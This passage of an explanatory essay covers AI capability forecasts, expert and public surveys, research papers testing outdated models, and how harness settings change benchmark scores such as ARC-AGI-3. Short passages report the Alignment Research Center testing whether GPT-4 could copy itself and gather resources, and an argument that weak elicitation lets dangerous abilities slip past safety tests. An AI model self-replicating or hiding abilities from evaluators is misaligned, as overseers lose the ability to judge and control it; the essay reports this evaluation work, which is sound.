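Benchmark forecasts cover a year or two. The best-known evidence on longer-range forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences four times. It asks them when "high-level machine intelligence" will be feasible, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asks separately when machines will be able to take over every occupation.

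| When researchers answered | Even odds that machines can do every task | Even odds that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| June to August 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| Autumn 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) drew on 738 responses and originally gave the first date as 2059. The group changed it to 2060 after small corrections to its code and data. The 2016 date was 2061, so researchers as a group had barely changed their forecast in the six years that brought GPT-2, GPT-3 and InstructGPT. AI Impacts described the new forecast as "about eight years shorter" because it was counting the years still to go, and six of those eight years had passed between the surveys.

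*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported that the forecast date then moved 13 years earlier in about 14 months. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, but so did GPT-4, Google's Bard, Microsoft's Bing chatbot and two versions of Claude. In the same period, prominent people signed two open letters on the dangers of AI, and governments began to discuss regulation. GPT-4 was stronger than any model the public had used before, so researchers had good reason to change their dates even if they had judged ChatGPT perfectly. Without a survey in, say, January 2023, we can't separate ChatGPT's effect on the forecasts from these other influences.

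AI Impacts had also changed whom it asked, inviting authors from six conferences and journals instead of two. Grace and colleagues found no notable effect from this, and a rough calculation supports their finding. The biggest difference they report between groups is that respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the others. Even if the share of these respondents had risen by 20 percentage points, the average date would be only about two years earlier.

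A shift of 13 years also sounds more dramatic than it is. To combine the answers, AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's probabilities and averages the curves, then looks for the year in which the average reaches 50%. The average curve rises slowly, so a modest change in probability moves that year a long way. The 2022 survey gave a 10% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060. On a straight line between these points, the chance by 2047 was

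$$10+40\times\frac{2047-2029}{2060-2029}\approx 33\%.$$

In a 2023 survey, AI researchers estimated a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, about 17 percentage points higher than in the 2022 survey. The real increase was probably a little smaller, because the 17-point figure assumes a straight line between the 2022 forecasts, and the actual curve bends. The date for a 10% chance moved only from 2029 to 2027.

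Forecasts for specific tasks changed even less. Across the 32 tasks included in both surveys, the expected date moved one year earlier on average, with 21 tasks moving earlier and 11 later. The largest change was in the distant dates, which suggests that researchers had changed their minds more about future progress than about current capabilities. If ChatGPT had mainly shown them that existing systems were better than they had thought, the nearest milestones would probably have moved clearly, since those depend most on what systems can already do.

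The wording of the question affects forecasts about as much as a year of news does. In 2023, half the respondents gave the year in which they thought the chance would reach 50%, and their combined answer was 17 years away. The other half gave the chance for particular years, and their answers put the 50% point 34 years away. AI Impacts gives the two forms equal weight. Even the 34-year forecast was shorter than the 37 years reported in 2022, so the wording can't account for the shift between surveys, but it does make any single date unreliable.

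The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is harder to explain. A machine that can do every task better than people should be able to do every job, yet researchers in 2023 put the two milestones 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues don't know why. Thinking about surgeons and lorry drivers first may make people more cautious, or some respondents may have assumed that firms would have to adopt the machines, although they were told not to.

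AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio, the 1,580 researchers who took part put the date for high-level machine intelligence at 2042, five years earlier than before. Researchers had known about ChatGPT for two years by then, so something else must have caused at least part of the shift. The survey team thought that people at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where the team finds participants. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) mentions a possible bias in the other direction, since surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

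These answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published. They are good evidence of how opinion moved, but they don't reliably predict when the machines will arrive. Grace, who has led all four surveys, likewise advises readers in *FAQ* to treat the forecasts as rough estimates.

### People who moved early, and some who overshot

While most of the surveyed researchers were standing by a date near 2060, others had already changed theirs. In 2022, before ChatGPT, forecasters on Metaculus brought forward their date for "weakly general AI". Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for a long 2020 report on when AI might transform the economy, also moved her dates earlier in an August 2022 update. The research published that spring and summer was enough to persuade these forecasters, who followed it as a hobby or a job.

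In August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a forecast written as a year-by-year story. He described large companies in 2022 training their models to answer questions and to chat. He predicted that people would find these chatbots fun but erratic, that intellectuals would call them shallow, and that excitement about AI would then grow rapidly. Kokotajlo had no access to a secret model when he wrote this, yet it describes the winter of 2022 well.

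One successful scenario is still weak evidence. Many people write about the future of AI, and readers remember the ones who were right. There is also no agreed way to score a story, so a sympathetic reader can count the correct predictions and overlook the others. But Kokotajlo's scenario refutes the claim that nobody could have seen ChatGPT coming. He wrote it by extending trends that were public in 2021 and assuming that companies would act on them.

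Kokotajlo later helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes its outlook as one where this automation leads to a surge in abilities. So far, progress has been slower than the scenario predicted. Extending trends served Kokotajlo well in 2021 but made his 2025 forecast somewhat too fast. If AI systems that can take over AI research do arrive soon, predicting them months or even a couple of years too early will still be a much smaller error than expecting them around 2060.

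The Metaculus forecast date for weakly general AI also moved later between 2025 and July 2026, when the site listed it as August 2028, even though AI progressed rapidly in that period. The question requires a single system to pass several specific tests, including a demanding Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, and one in which it must learn an old video game. Companies have little reason to arrange these tests, so the date may have slipped because forecasters doubted that anyone would run them rather than because they thought less of the models.

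Forecasts were still proving too slow in 2026. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) discusses two of its writer's predictions for that year. In mid-January, the writer forecast how long the software tasks that AI systems could complete with a 50% success rate would take a person by the end of the year. By early March, that forecast already looked clearly too conservative. The writer had also predicted that no AI would get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year, and decided in the summer that this prediction had failed too, although a closer look showed that the case was more ambiguous.

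The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters every month. It has asked when AI systems would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasting ability. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several models were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

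AI models have reached parity with human forecasters but have not yet beaten them, so even the 2028 forecast may turn out to be right. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, also disputes the comparison. The human scores date from 2024, and the company's *Not So Fast* argues that collecting new ones would update the test without fixing its flaws. The company also says that AI models have not matched superforecasters in its work for clients, though it admits that the sample is small. It has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it also cites Metaculus, whose professional forecasters have beaten AI models in every quarterly competition "by a large margin".

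In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters were more sceptical than experts on every AI question in the table. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a panel survey from April and May 2026 in which the superforecasters' median date for artificial general intelligence was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. Both dates assume that it arrives before 2100, and the definition is demanding because the AI must outdo a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The superforecasters were slightly less sceptical than the experts in this survey, although the panel is new and the question is different.

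Medians also don't show how much the experts disagree. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites an earlier survey that asked the same panel how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a few famous open problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. Whether or not AI solves one by then, a large group of experts will have been badly wrong, so either outcome could be reported as a surprise to experts.

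### Why so many forecasts were too low

One proposed cause is that forecasters gave too little weight to the growth of computing power. The MMLU results support this, since the gains up to June 2023 came mainly from GPT-4, a larger and better-trained model. Steinhardt thought he had slightly underestimated how much such a model would help. He had calculated the benefit of making a model bigger with the same training data, and forgot that companies would also increase the data.

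But researchers did know that computing power mattered. When Grace and colleagues asked them in 2023 what would have slowed the past decade's progress most, they ranked a smaller fall in the cost of computing first, by a narrow margin. Forecasters could also give computing power too much weight, as Andy Jones did when he expected projects a hundred times larger within months of GPT-3.

New methods explain the MATH result better. In 2021 the forecasters could hardly have known that writing out steps and voting over many attempts would help so much. The following year's gain also came partly from a change of method. A team at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on its own correct solutions, written one step per line. The team said this was meant to teach the format, not new skills, but Steinhardt guessed it had raised the score by about 8 points. If so, this is another case of light training bringing out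 an ability the model already had. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such leaps are.

Bias towards the status quo is the most popular explanation, but it fits the records worst. In its support, one participant recalled that Hypermind displayed the current score next to each question, and suspected that this lowered the forecasts of less informed participants. Yet the same forecasters expected the MATH record to nearly double in a year, and they overestimated progress on altered pictures. The tournament's participants overestimated cheap hydrogen and carbon capture by wide margins. A general reluctance to imagine change would have made those forecasts too low as well. At most, forecasters were reluctant to imagine how fast language models in particular could improve.

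In the tournament, most individual forecasters did no better than a program that predicted no change, or one that continued the current trend. This was partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly, so the result is not a reason to expect AI to stop improving. On the MATH benchmark, where the record had been 6.9%, a forecast of no change would have been even further from the actual score of 50.3% than the forecasters' predictions were.

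Forecasters can allow for methods nobody has invented yet without guessing what they will be. The reader who recalled the early MATH results suggested looking at how quickly scores had risen on older benchmarks after their release. On one of them, LAMBADA, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year, almost exactly what later happened on MATH. Steinhardt drew a similar lesson from his own list of likely improvements. Nearly all of them happened, but a cause he had left off the list also added to the gain, so he advised forecasters to leave room for "other" causes.

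## How people judge AI by weaker systems than the best

Forecasters kept up with published results, but most people judge AI by the model they last tried or read about, which is often well behind the best. They may judge that model accurately and still underrate AI in general. A capability overhang in the strict sense, meaning the unused abilities of a single model, is a different problem with the same effect.

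The *public frontier* is the strongest model that the general public can use at a given date, whether or not they have to pay. If $E$ measures a model's ability, the best model in existence is ahead of the one somebody has used by

$$E_{\text{best}}-E_{\text{used}}=(E_{\text{best}}-E_{\text{public}})+(E_{\text{public}}-E_{\text{used}}).$$

A company can close the gap between its best model and the best publicly available one by releasing its model. But many people may still use weaker models long after the release, because their choice depends on prices, default settings and habit.

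### GPT-4 before its release

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a report on the model's risks. That was at least three months before ChatGPT launched on the older GPT-3.5. People who tried ChatGPT that December could understandably have mistaken it for the best AI in existence, since OpenAI didn't release GPT-4 until 14 March 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT.

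OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 to look for dangerous behaviour in GPT-4, and more than 50 eventually took part. Those who started early had already used GPT-4 when ChatGPT, a weaker model, was released.

OpenAI's *GPT‑4* (2023) reports that GPT-4 was 40% more likely than GPT-3.5 to give factual responses on the company's own tests. According to the system card, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 at avoiding false claims about the world. If both figures describe the same test, GPT-3.5 scored about 48% ($0.19/0.40$) and GPT-4 about 67%.

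But those figures describe the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which did not exist when ChatGPT launched. In the announcement that Willison (2023) quotes, OpenAI said it had spent six months improving the model's behaviour, partly with lessons from ChatGPT. It also trained GPT-4 on feedback from ChatGPT's users. OpenAI's expert testers struggled to use the base model from August 2022, and the company concentrated on instruction-trained versions instead. The best model in November 2022 was therefore ahead of the best public one, but probably by a smaller margin than people saw in March 2023.

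OpenAI said it did the six months of work partly to avoid speeding up a race between AI companies. It asked forecasters with good track records how the launch might affect that risk, and they predicted that waiting another six months and announcing the model more quietly would each reduce it. OpenAI added that it had learned from recent launches that a quiet announcement has limited effect when people can easily try a new ability. It didn't name the launches, but the description fits ChatGPT.

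Even the people testing GPT-4 sometimes judged a weaker system than the one the public got. The Alignment Research Center, an outside group, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to other computers and gather resources without help, and concluded that the versions it tried could not. The group had no access to the final version, which could handle longer texts and solved some problems better, and it could not train the model further. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable verdict would require testing the final version and training the model further.

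Another tester connected GPT-4 to a search engine for chemical papers, a database of molecules and a purchasing tool, and it found purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug. Someone who had only typed questions into GPT-4 would not have seen this ability, because it depended on those tools. About a week after the release, Clark wrote in a post that Willison reproduces that GPT-4 had a capability overhang and that neither OpenAI nor its partners had "a clue" about its true extent. Clark's company competed with OpenAI, but the system card partly supports his claim.

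People may also not have made full use of GPT-3.5. OpenAI's launch partners indicated that GPT-4 made it easier to build some applications that might already have been possible with GPT-3.5, but that developers had not explored because the older model was harder to experiment with. This evidence is second-hand, cautiously worded, and from a company with a new model to sell, but it describes an elicitation gap that a better model helped to reveal.

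### What Americans told pollsters

Since 2021, Pew has asked American adults six times how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel. Pew Research Center (2026) gives these results, in percentages:

| Survey dates | More excited than concerned | More concerned than excited | Equally both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 18 | 37 | 45 |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 15 | 38 | 46 |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 10 | 52 | 36 |
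| 12–18 August 2024 | 11 | 51 | 38 |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 10 | 50 | 38 |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 9 | 52 | 37 |

The second survey began in December 2022, 12 days after ChatGPT's launch, yet concern was almost the same as a year earlier. This is not very surprising, because most respondents had probably never used ChatGPT. Even if all of its first million users had been American adults, they would have made up only about 0.4% of the adult population.

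Concern then rose by 14 points in less than eight months and has barely changed since. As with the surveys of AI researchers, too much else happened in those months to isolate ChatGPT's effect. But the timing shows that the launch alone had little immediate effect on how the wider public felt.

Pew changed the wording of the question after 2021. The 2021 version began by describing AI programs as designed to learn tasks that people typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures, and the later version dropped this introduction. The new wording could have hidden a change in opinion between 2021 and 2022, but only if the two effects happened to cancel out. It can't explain the jump in 2023, because Pew used the same wording in December 2022 and summer 2023.

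Overall concern has held steady since 2023, but it has moved in opposite directions in different age groups. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026 among adults under 30, while it fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64. Figures for a single age group are less certain than the total, but these changes are too large to dismiss easily.

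Young adults are also among the heaviest users. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 57% of adults under 50 use ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older adults. Unfamiliarity alone therefore can't explain concern about AI.

Saying they are more concerned than excited about AI also doesn't show how capable people think it is. One person may worry because they expect AI to do their job well, and another because they expect their employer to use it even though it does the job badly. McClain and Park also found that 71% of adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. This is closer to a belief about what AI will be able to do, but it also depends on what people expect companies and governments to do with it.

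Gottfried and colleagues report that 63% of adults surveyed by Pew in February 2026 thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right, 2% thought it was too slow, and 16% weren't sure. "Too quickly" is a judgement about what is desirable, so this result doesn't show that the public has noticed how fast AI is improving. Someone who believes AI has barely improved since 2023 can still think it is advancing too quickly for schools to cope.

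Someone's surprise at what AI can do is also a poor guide to how fast they think it is improving. Suppose AI's abilities rise by one point a year on a hypothetical scale, from 2 in 2019 to 5 in 2022. Someone who last paid attention in 2019 tries ChatGPT and raises their estimate from 2 to 5. They will get the pace right if they spread the change over the three years they missed, but they will greatly overestimate it if they assume AI was still at 2 the month before.

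The same person may go another four years without trying a new model. By 2026 the true level is 9, but they still remember a 5. They overestimated the pace in 2022 and underestimate the level in 2026, although AI progressed at the same speed throughout. The fourth premise of the overhang argument, that people misjudged the pace because they underrated existing systems, covers only some of the errors that can result.

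More Americans have now tried a chatbot. Gottfried and colleagues put the share who use ChatGPT at 18% in 2023, 23% in 2024, 34% in 2025 and 44% in 2026. Through 2025, Pew asked people who had heard of ChatGPT whether they had ever used it, but in 2026 it asked about several chatbots together. This makes the increase from 2025 to 2026 less certain, but the share had already nearly doubled between 2023 and 2025. In Pew's June 2025 survey, 95% of adults had heard at least a little about AI.

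Use of any chatbot reached 49% in February 2026, and 24% of adults used one every day. More people, 60%, said they read the AI summaries that appear above search results. Search engines have to produce these summaries almost instantly for a vast number of searches, so companies are unlikely to use their strongest and slowest models. These summaries may be the only text some Americans knowingly read from a language model.

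None of these surveys asked what people thought the best system could do, and all of them covered only the United States. To test the fourth premise, a pollster would need to ask people whether any existing system can do specific tasks, when they last used a chatbot, and which one. Repeating this with the same people each year would show whether they misjudged how fast AI was improving or only how capable it was.

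### Free models, paid models and default settings

By 2025 many people had access to far better models than the ones they were using, most clearly reasoning models. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, made its reasoning model R1 free to use that January. ChatGPT users could choose a reasoning model from a menu, but most did not.

On 10 August 2025, just after OpenAI launched GPT-5, Willison (2025) quoted Altman's figures for the share of users who used a reasoning model each day. It had risen from less than 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to the paid Plus plan. GPT-5 could switch to longer reasoning automatically, so users no longer had to find the right model in a menu.

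These are daily figures, so the share of free users who had ever tried a reasoning model could have been well above 1%. If a random 1% of users tried one each day, about a quarter would have tried one within a month ($1-0.99^{30}\approx 26\%$). More likely, the same enthusiasts used them every day and most free users had never seen one. Altman was also defending a launch that had drawn complaints, and curiosity about a new model may have raised the later figures.

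The Plus figures are more informative because price can't explain them. These subscribers were paying for reasoning models, yet on a typical day 93% of them did not use one. A change in the default settings narrowed this use gap within days. Fast Company's *You're using ChatGPT all wrong* (2025) blamed the low use on confusing model names and on reasoning models being slower and costing more to run, which is why companies tended to make users opt in. Someone with a quick question may also not have needed a reasoning model.

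A year later, free users were much better off. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* announced that GPT-5.6 Luna would become the default model for free users, with unlimited text chats and a "Think" button for harder questions. Paying users got the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, with a slider to control how long it thinks.

OpenAI tested Luna and Sol on financial, medical and legal questions that require factual detail. Answers with at least one factual error were about 62% less common from Luna and 68% less common from Sol than from an earlier model, GPT-5.5 Instant. On this measure, being one model out of date matters far more than not paying. These are the company's own tests, and they don't cover long programming tasks, where the difference between Luna and Sol may be greater.

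Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, described the effect on public debate in April 2026. In a post that Thread Reader reproduces, he wrote that many people had tried free ChatGPT at some point the year before and let it shape their views "a little too much". They shared videos of ChatGPT's voice mode failing at questions such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash. (You have to drive, since the car needs to be there.)

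People who use a chatbot's voice mode may well assume that they are talking to the company's best model. Willison (2026) pointed out that the voice mode ran on a much older and weaker one. When asked, it gave April 2024 as its knowledge cutoff. A model's account of itself isn't always reliable, but a cutoff two years in the past is consistent with an older model.

Karpathy contrasted these people with a second group, who pay for the latest models and use them in harnesses such as OpenAI's Codex for programming, mathematics and research. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports his view that progress in those fields has been massive and that the two groups are talking past each other. He based this on what he saw on social media, where people share the funniest failures and the most impressive successes, so his account doesn't show how large either group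 is.

Both groups may be right about the systems and tasks they know. The voice mode did fail at simple questions, and Codex could spend an hour reorganising a large program. Each group goes wrong when it generalises. A programmer who sees only Codex's successes may expect too much of a chatbot that gives medical advice, and someone who laughs at the voice mode may expect too little of Codex. Even a subscriber who uses ChatGPT's strongest chat settings may never see what a model can do with tools and an hour to work.

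Benedict Evans, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that if people can't think of anything to do with a chatbot on an average day, it hasn't changed their lives. He suspects that OpenAI talks about a "capability gap" to avoid admitting that it lacks a product people clearly want. On this view, people who rarely use ChatGPT may know quite well what it can do and have little use for it, rather than underestimating it.

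The American figures partly support Evans. About half of chatbot users in the US use one every day, and the rest use one several times a week or less. But Evans also notes that at least 90% of ChatGPT's users don't pay, and he expects advertising to let OpenAI offer them stronger models in the hope that they will use it more. If stronger models do increase use, then weak models caused some of the low use; otherwise, Evans's explanation will look better than OpenAI's.

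### Research papers about older models

Many published studies of AI also test older or cheaper models. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how far these models are behind the best ones. They searched a large database of research papers for terms such as "ChatGPT" and found 112,303 records from January 2022 to April 2026. They then used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts, and kept 18,574 papers that tested named language models on practical work in areas such as medicine, law, education and programming.

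To compare models, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The scale is arbitrary, with GPT-5 fixed at 150, so only differences between models mean anything. For each paper, Gringras and Salahshoor took the best model that the researchers had tested and subtracted its score from that of the best model available to the public or to paying customers on the day of the test:

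$$\text{gap}=E_{\text{public frontier}}-E_{\text{best model tested}}.$$

The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which it could be calculated. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 142.0 and Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.9, a difference of 7.9. Each generation of models is estimated to score about 12 points higher than the last, so the typical paper tested a model almost a generation behind. The gap also grew by about 4 points with each publication year, or roughly one generation every three years.

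These results depend heavily on when the researchers ran their tests, but only 18.4% of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could read included the test date. For the rest, they assumed that the tests took place 180 days before publication. The table shows how much this assumption affects the results.

| Assumption about the test date | Median gap |
|---|---|
| On the day of publication | 14.84 points |
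| 180 days before publication | 10.45 points |
| 365 days before publication | 3.83 points |
| No assumption: only the 746 papers with a stated date and a usable score | 3.52 points |

In the 746 papers that reported when researchers ran their tests, the gap was only a third as large as the headline figure. These papers may understate the gap in the rest, since careful researchers may be more likely both to report the date and to choose a recent model. But if a year typically passes between test and publication, the other papers would also have a gap of about 4 points. The claim that researchers usually test models below the frontier is therefore more secure than the claim that they choose models almost a generation old.

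The 14.84-point gap is more relevant to a reader, however. A doctor who reads a paper on the day it comes out wants to know how its results relate to the models available that day, whether the delay happened in the laboratory or at the journal. Since few papers state a test date, the first row of the table is close to the gap at publication. That gap grows as people go on citing the paper.

Many researchers report only that they tested "ChatGPT", which has run on many models, and this makes the gap harder to measure. Gringras and Salahshoor counted these cases as GPT-3.5. When they instead guessed the model from the date, the median gap fell only slightly, to 9.01 points. Even researchers who named their models often tested ones that were behind the best available, and GPT-4o, from 2024, was still the most common choice in papers published in early 2026.

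A model's settings also affect its results. Among full papers that tested a model able to reason at length, only 21.2% reported whether reasoning was turned on. Small handicaps can also compound. In an illustration by Gringras and Salahshoor, nine independent limitations, such as a cheaper model or a lack of tools, each leave 90% of a system's performance, so only $0.9^9\approx 39\%$ remains. Their worked example relies on estimates for six of its nine steps.

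Many abstracts then leave out these details. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts, give or take about 5 points, draw a conclusion about AI or language models in general instead of the models tested. They coded a sample of papers themselves to correct for mistakes by the language model that read the rest. In their hypothetical example, a study of a small model with reasoning off and no web search might conclude that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A newspaper could then report that AI fails at diagnosis without anyone having made anything up.

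Gringras and Salahshoor caution that distance from the frontier is "not distance from truth". They didn't repeat any of the studies with better models, which might fail in the same way, so they can't say how many conclusions would change.

Gringras and Salahshoor also compared the models tested in papers with negative and positive conclusions. After allowing for field and year, they found no clear difference in how close the models were to the frontier. If anything, the models in negative papers were slightly closer, by 0.29 points. This counts against the idea that old models make the literature too pessimistic, and suggests that researchers don't usually reach negative conclusions just because they picked a worse model. It doesn't rule out underestimation, because a paper that praises an old model may also understate what AI can do.

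Researchers can also have good reasons to test an older or cheaper model. Gottfried and colleagues found that 20% of American adults use chatbots for medical advice, and most of them presumably don't pay. A doctor can learn more about what these patients are reading from a study of the free version than from one of the strongest model. Such a study is misleading only if its abstract presents the results as findings about "AI" in general.

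The index also can't include models that nobody outside a company can use. By Gringras and Salahshoor's rule, someone who tested the best public model in November 2022 would have a gap of zero, although GPT-4 had already finished training. Their figures therefore measure the distance to the best public model, and the best model in existence may be further ahead.

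## Whether today's systems are underestimated, and whether early release helps

The fifth premise of the overhang argument is that people underestimate today's systems much as they underestimated those of 2022. Even a researcher who tests the newest public model can get a score well below what the model could achieve, because the prompt, the tools and the surrounding software all affect the result. Some people who accept this premise want companies to release AI early so that the public gradually learns what it can do, while others who accept it oppose early release.

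### Gains without retraining

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared methods that people had applied to models after their original training. Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten on a knowledge test may represent very different amounts of progress, so the team converted each gain into computing power. Suppose a model trained with computing $C$ does as well with the method as a model trained with $C'$ does without it. The compute-equivalent gain is then

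$$\text{CEG}=\frac{C'}{C}.$$

The team ran no experiments of its own and could often give only a lower bound for the gain. Toolformer, for example, is a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing to train. On those tests, learning to use tools was therefore worth at least a 20-fold increase in training compute.

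| Method | Gain in equivalent training compute | Cost of each answer, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tests, lower on others | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Over 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times |
| Toolformer's tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | The same |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 200 times |
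| InstructGPT's training | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | The same |

Most of the methods had a gain above 5, and any extra training they needed typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. If companies quadruple the computing used to train their largest models every year, a gain of 5 is worth $\log_4 5\approx 1.2$ years of growth, and a gain of 20 is worth about 2.2 years.

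The right method doesn't put a model two years ahead in general, though, because more training helps with almost everything, while a calculator helps with sums. The gains in InstructGPT's row range from nothing to several thousand, depending on the test. Some of the gains also don't come from hidden ability. A search engine supplies facts that the model may never have learned, whereas asking the model to write out its steps gives it no new facts. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate, but thought the estimates were informative as a group.

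They also expected people to keep finding such methods, so they proposed a "safety buffer". If a developer would consider a model dangerous at 80 on some scale, and later methods might add 15 points, the developer should start taking precautions at 65.

### One model, two harnesses

The clearest recent case comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all the games, and an AI system's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with a person.

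OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the company was puzzled when its model GPT-5.6 Sol, which had completed a Pokémon game, scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's researchers reviewed some of the attempts and found two causes in the official harness. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of its moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record when it grew beyond 175,000 characters.

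OpenAI then ran the games with two settings it already used in ChatGPT and Codex. One keeps the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. On the public games, Sol scored 38.3%, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI added that a low public score had surprised it before and turned out to have this kind of cause.

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, the benchmark's organisers tested it both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores on games that are not public, for each amount of reasoning that a user can request. Here are four of the six levels:

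| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's own context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best run in the standard harness cost $26,098. The best run in the other harness scored 37 points higher and cost $18,817, so anyone who could afford the first run could have afforded the second. Under the definition that includes a budget, those 37 points are a capability overhang for anyone who had seen only the standard harness's score.

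OpenAI's settings gave Astra no rules, maps or hints about the games. They mostly let it keep what it had already worked out, which is a good reason to call the extra points hidden ability. The people who set the human baseline also remembered their earlier thinking from one move to the next, so in that respect the second harness is the fairer comparison with a person.

The case for "added help" is that managing memory is part of the test. In the standard harness, the model has to decide what to write down for later. ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way, which Astra often couldn't do. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that 99.9% is the score of an assembled system, while OpenAI sells a model. The difference matters to developers who buy access to the model and write the rest of the software,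 although the settings are documented and any developer can turn them on. ChatGPT and Codex users get much of the assembled system by default.

The bottom row of the table complicates both readings. With reasoning effort set to none, there should be little private reasoning to keep, yet the score rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. Most of that gain presumably came from how OpenAI's settings handle the history of the game. If Astra writes its own summaries of that history, the gain still reflects its own ability, but if separate software handles much of the history, the gain is partly due to that software.

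The choice of harness also affects how fast AI appears to be improving. In the standard harness, OpenAI's best score rose 55 points, from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%. Many news reports, including one of TNW's own, compared 7.8% with 99.9%, an apparent gain of 92 points, but 37 of those points came from changing the harness. A reader who saw only Sol's official score would have underestimated Sol and then overestimated OpenAI's progress.

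ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness that gave it more help by letting it write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a route finder, then added rules for combat and a model of the guards' patrols. The organisers treat such results as the joint performance of a model and its tools, even though Astra wrote these tools itself.

Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, claims that its harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%, and TNW reports a similar result from Nvidia. Strands was promoting its own product, and engineers who adapt a harness to a known benchmark can build their own understanding of the games into it. But if the claim is correct, a model that Strands itself calls weaker than the newest ones had the ability to match Astra's best score.

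### Has the elicitation gap shrunk since GPT-4?

Gabriel Alfour, who had studied openly available models at the AI company Conjecture, argued on LessWrong in 2025 that AI is probably in an overhang and that this is dangerous. He wrote that most of GPT-3's now-known abilities were unknown when it came out. Companies can put their effort into exploring their current models or building the next ones, and competition pushes them towards building. He thought this left the newest models with many unexplored abilities.

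Alfour was mainly worried about safety rules that depend on tests, such as a promise to stop when a model gains a dangerous ability. If testers can't elicit that ability, a company may pass that point without knowing it. He thought people consistently underestimate the problem, because today's testers would have to be better at eliciting abilities than the researchers of the next two, five or ten years.

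In the most detailed reply, a forum member guessed that the elicitation gap had shrunk or stayed level since GPT-4. Companies now use reinforcement learning on a large scale, so the training itself elicits much of what a model can do. This fits Yue and colleagues' finding that such training greatly raised a small model's success on a single attempt without expanding the set of problems it could solve given many attempts.

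The same person suggested a way to estimate the maximum size of the remaining gap. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming, so models may perform below their ability on messier work. The estimate assumes that, with better elicitation, they would do as well on messy work as on checkable work. If a model completes 80% of programming tasks but 45% of comparable office tasks, the gap on the office tasks is at most about 35 points. The actual gap may be smaller, since some of those points may reflect a real lack of ability. The method also requires someone to decide which tasks are comparable.

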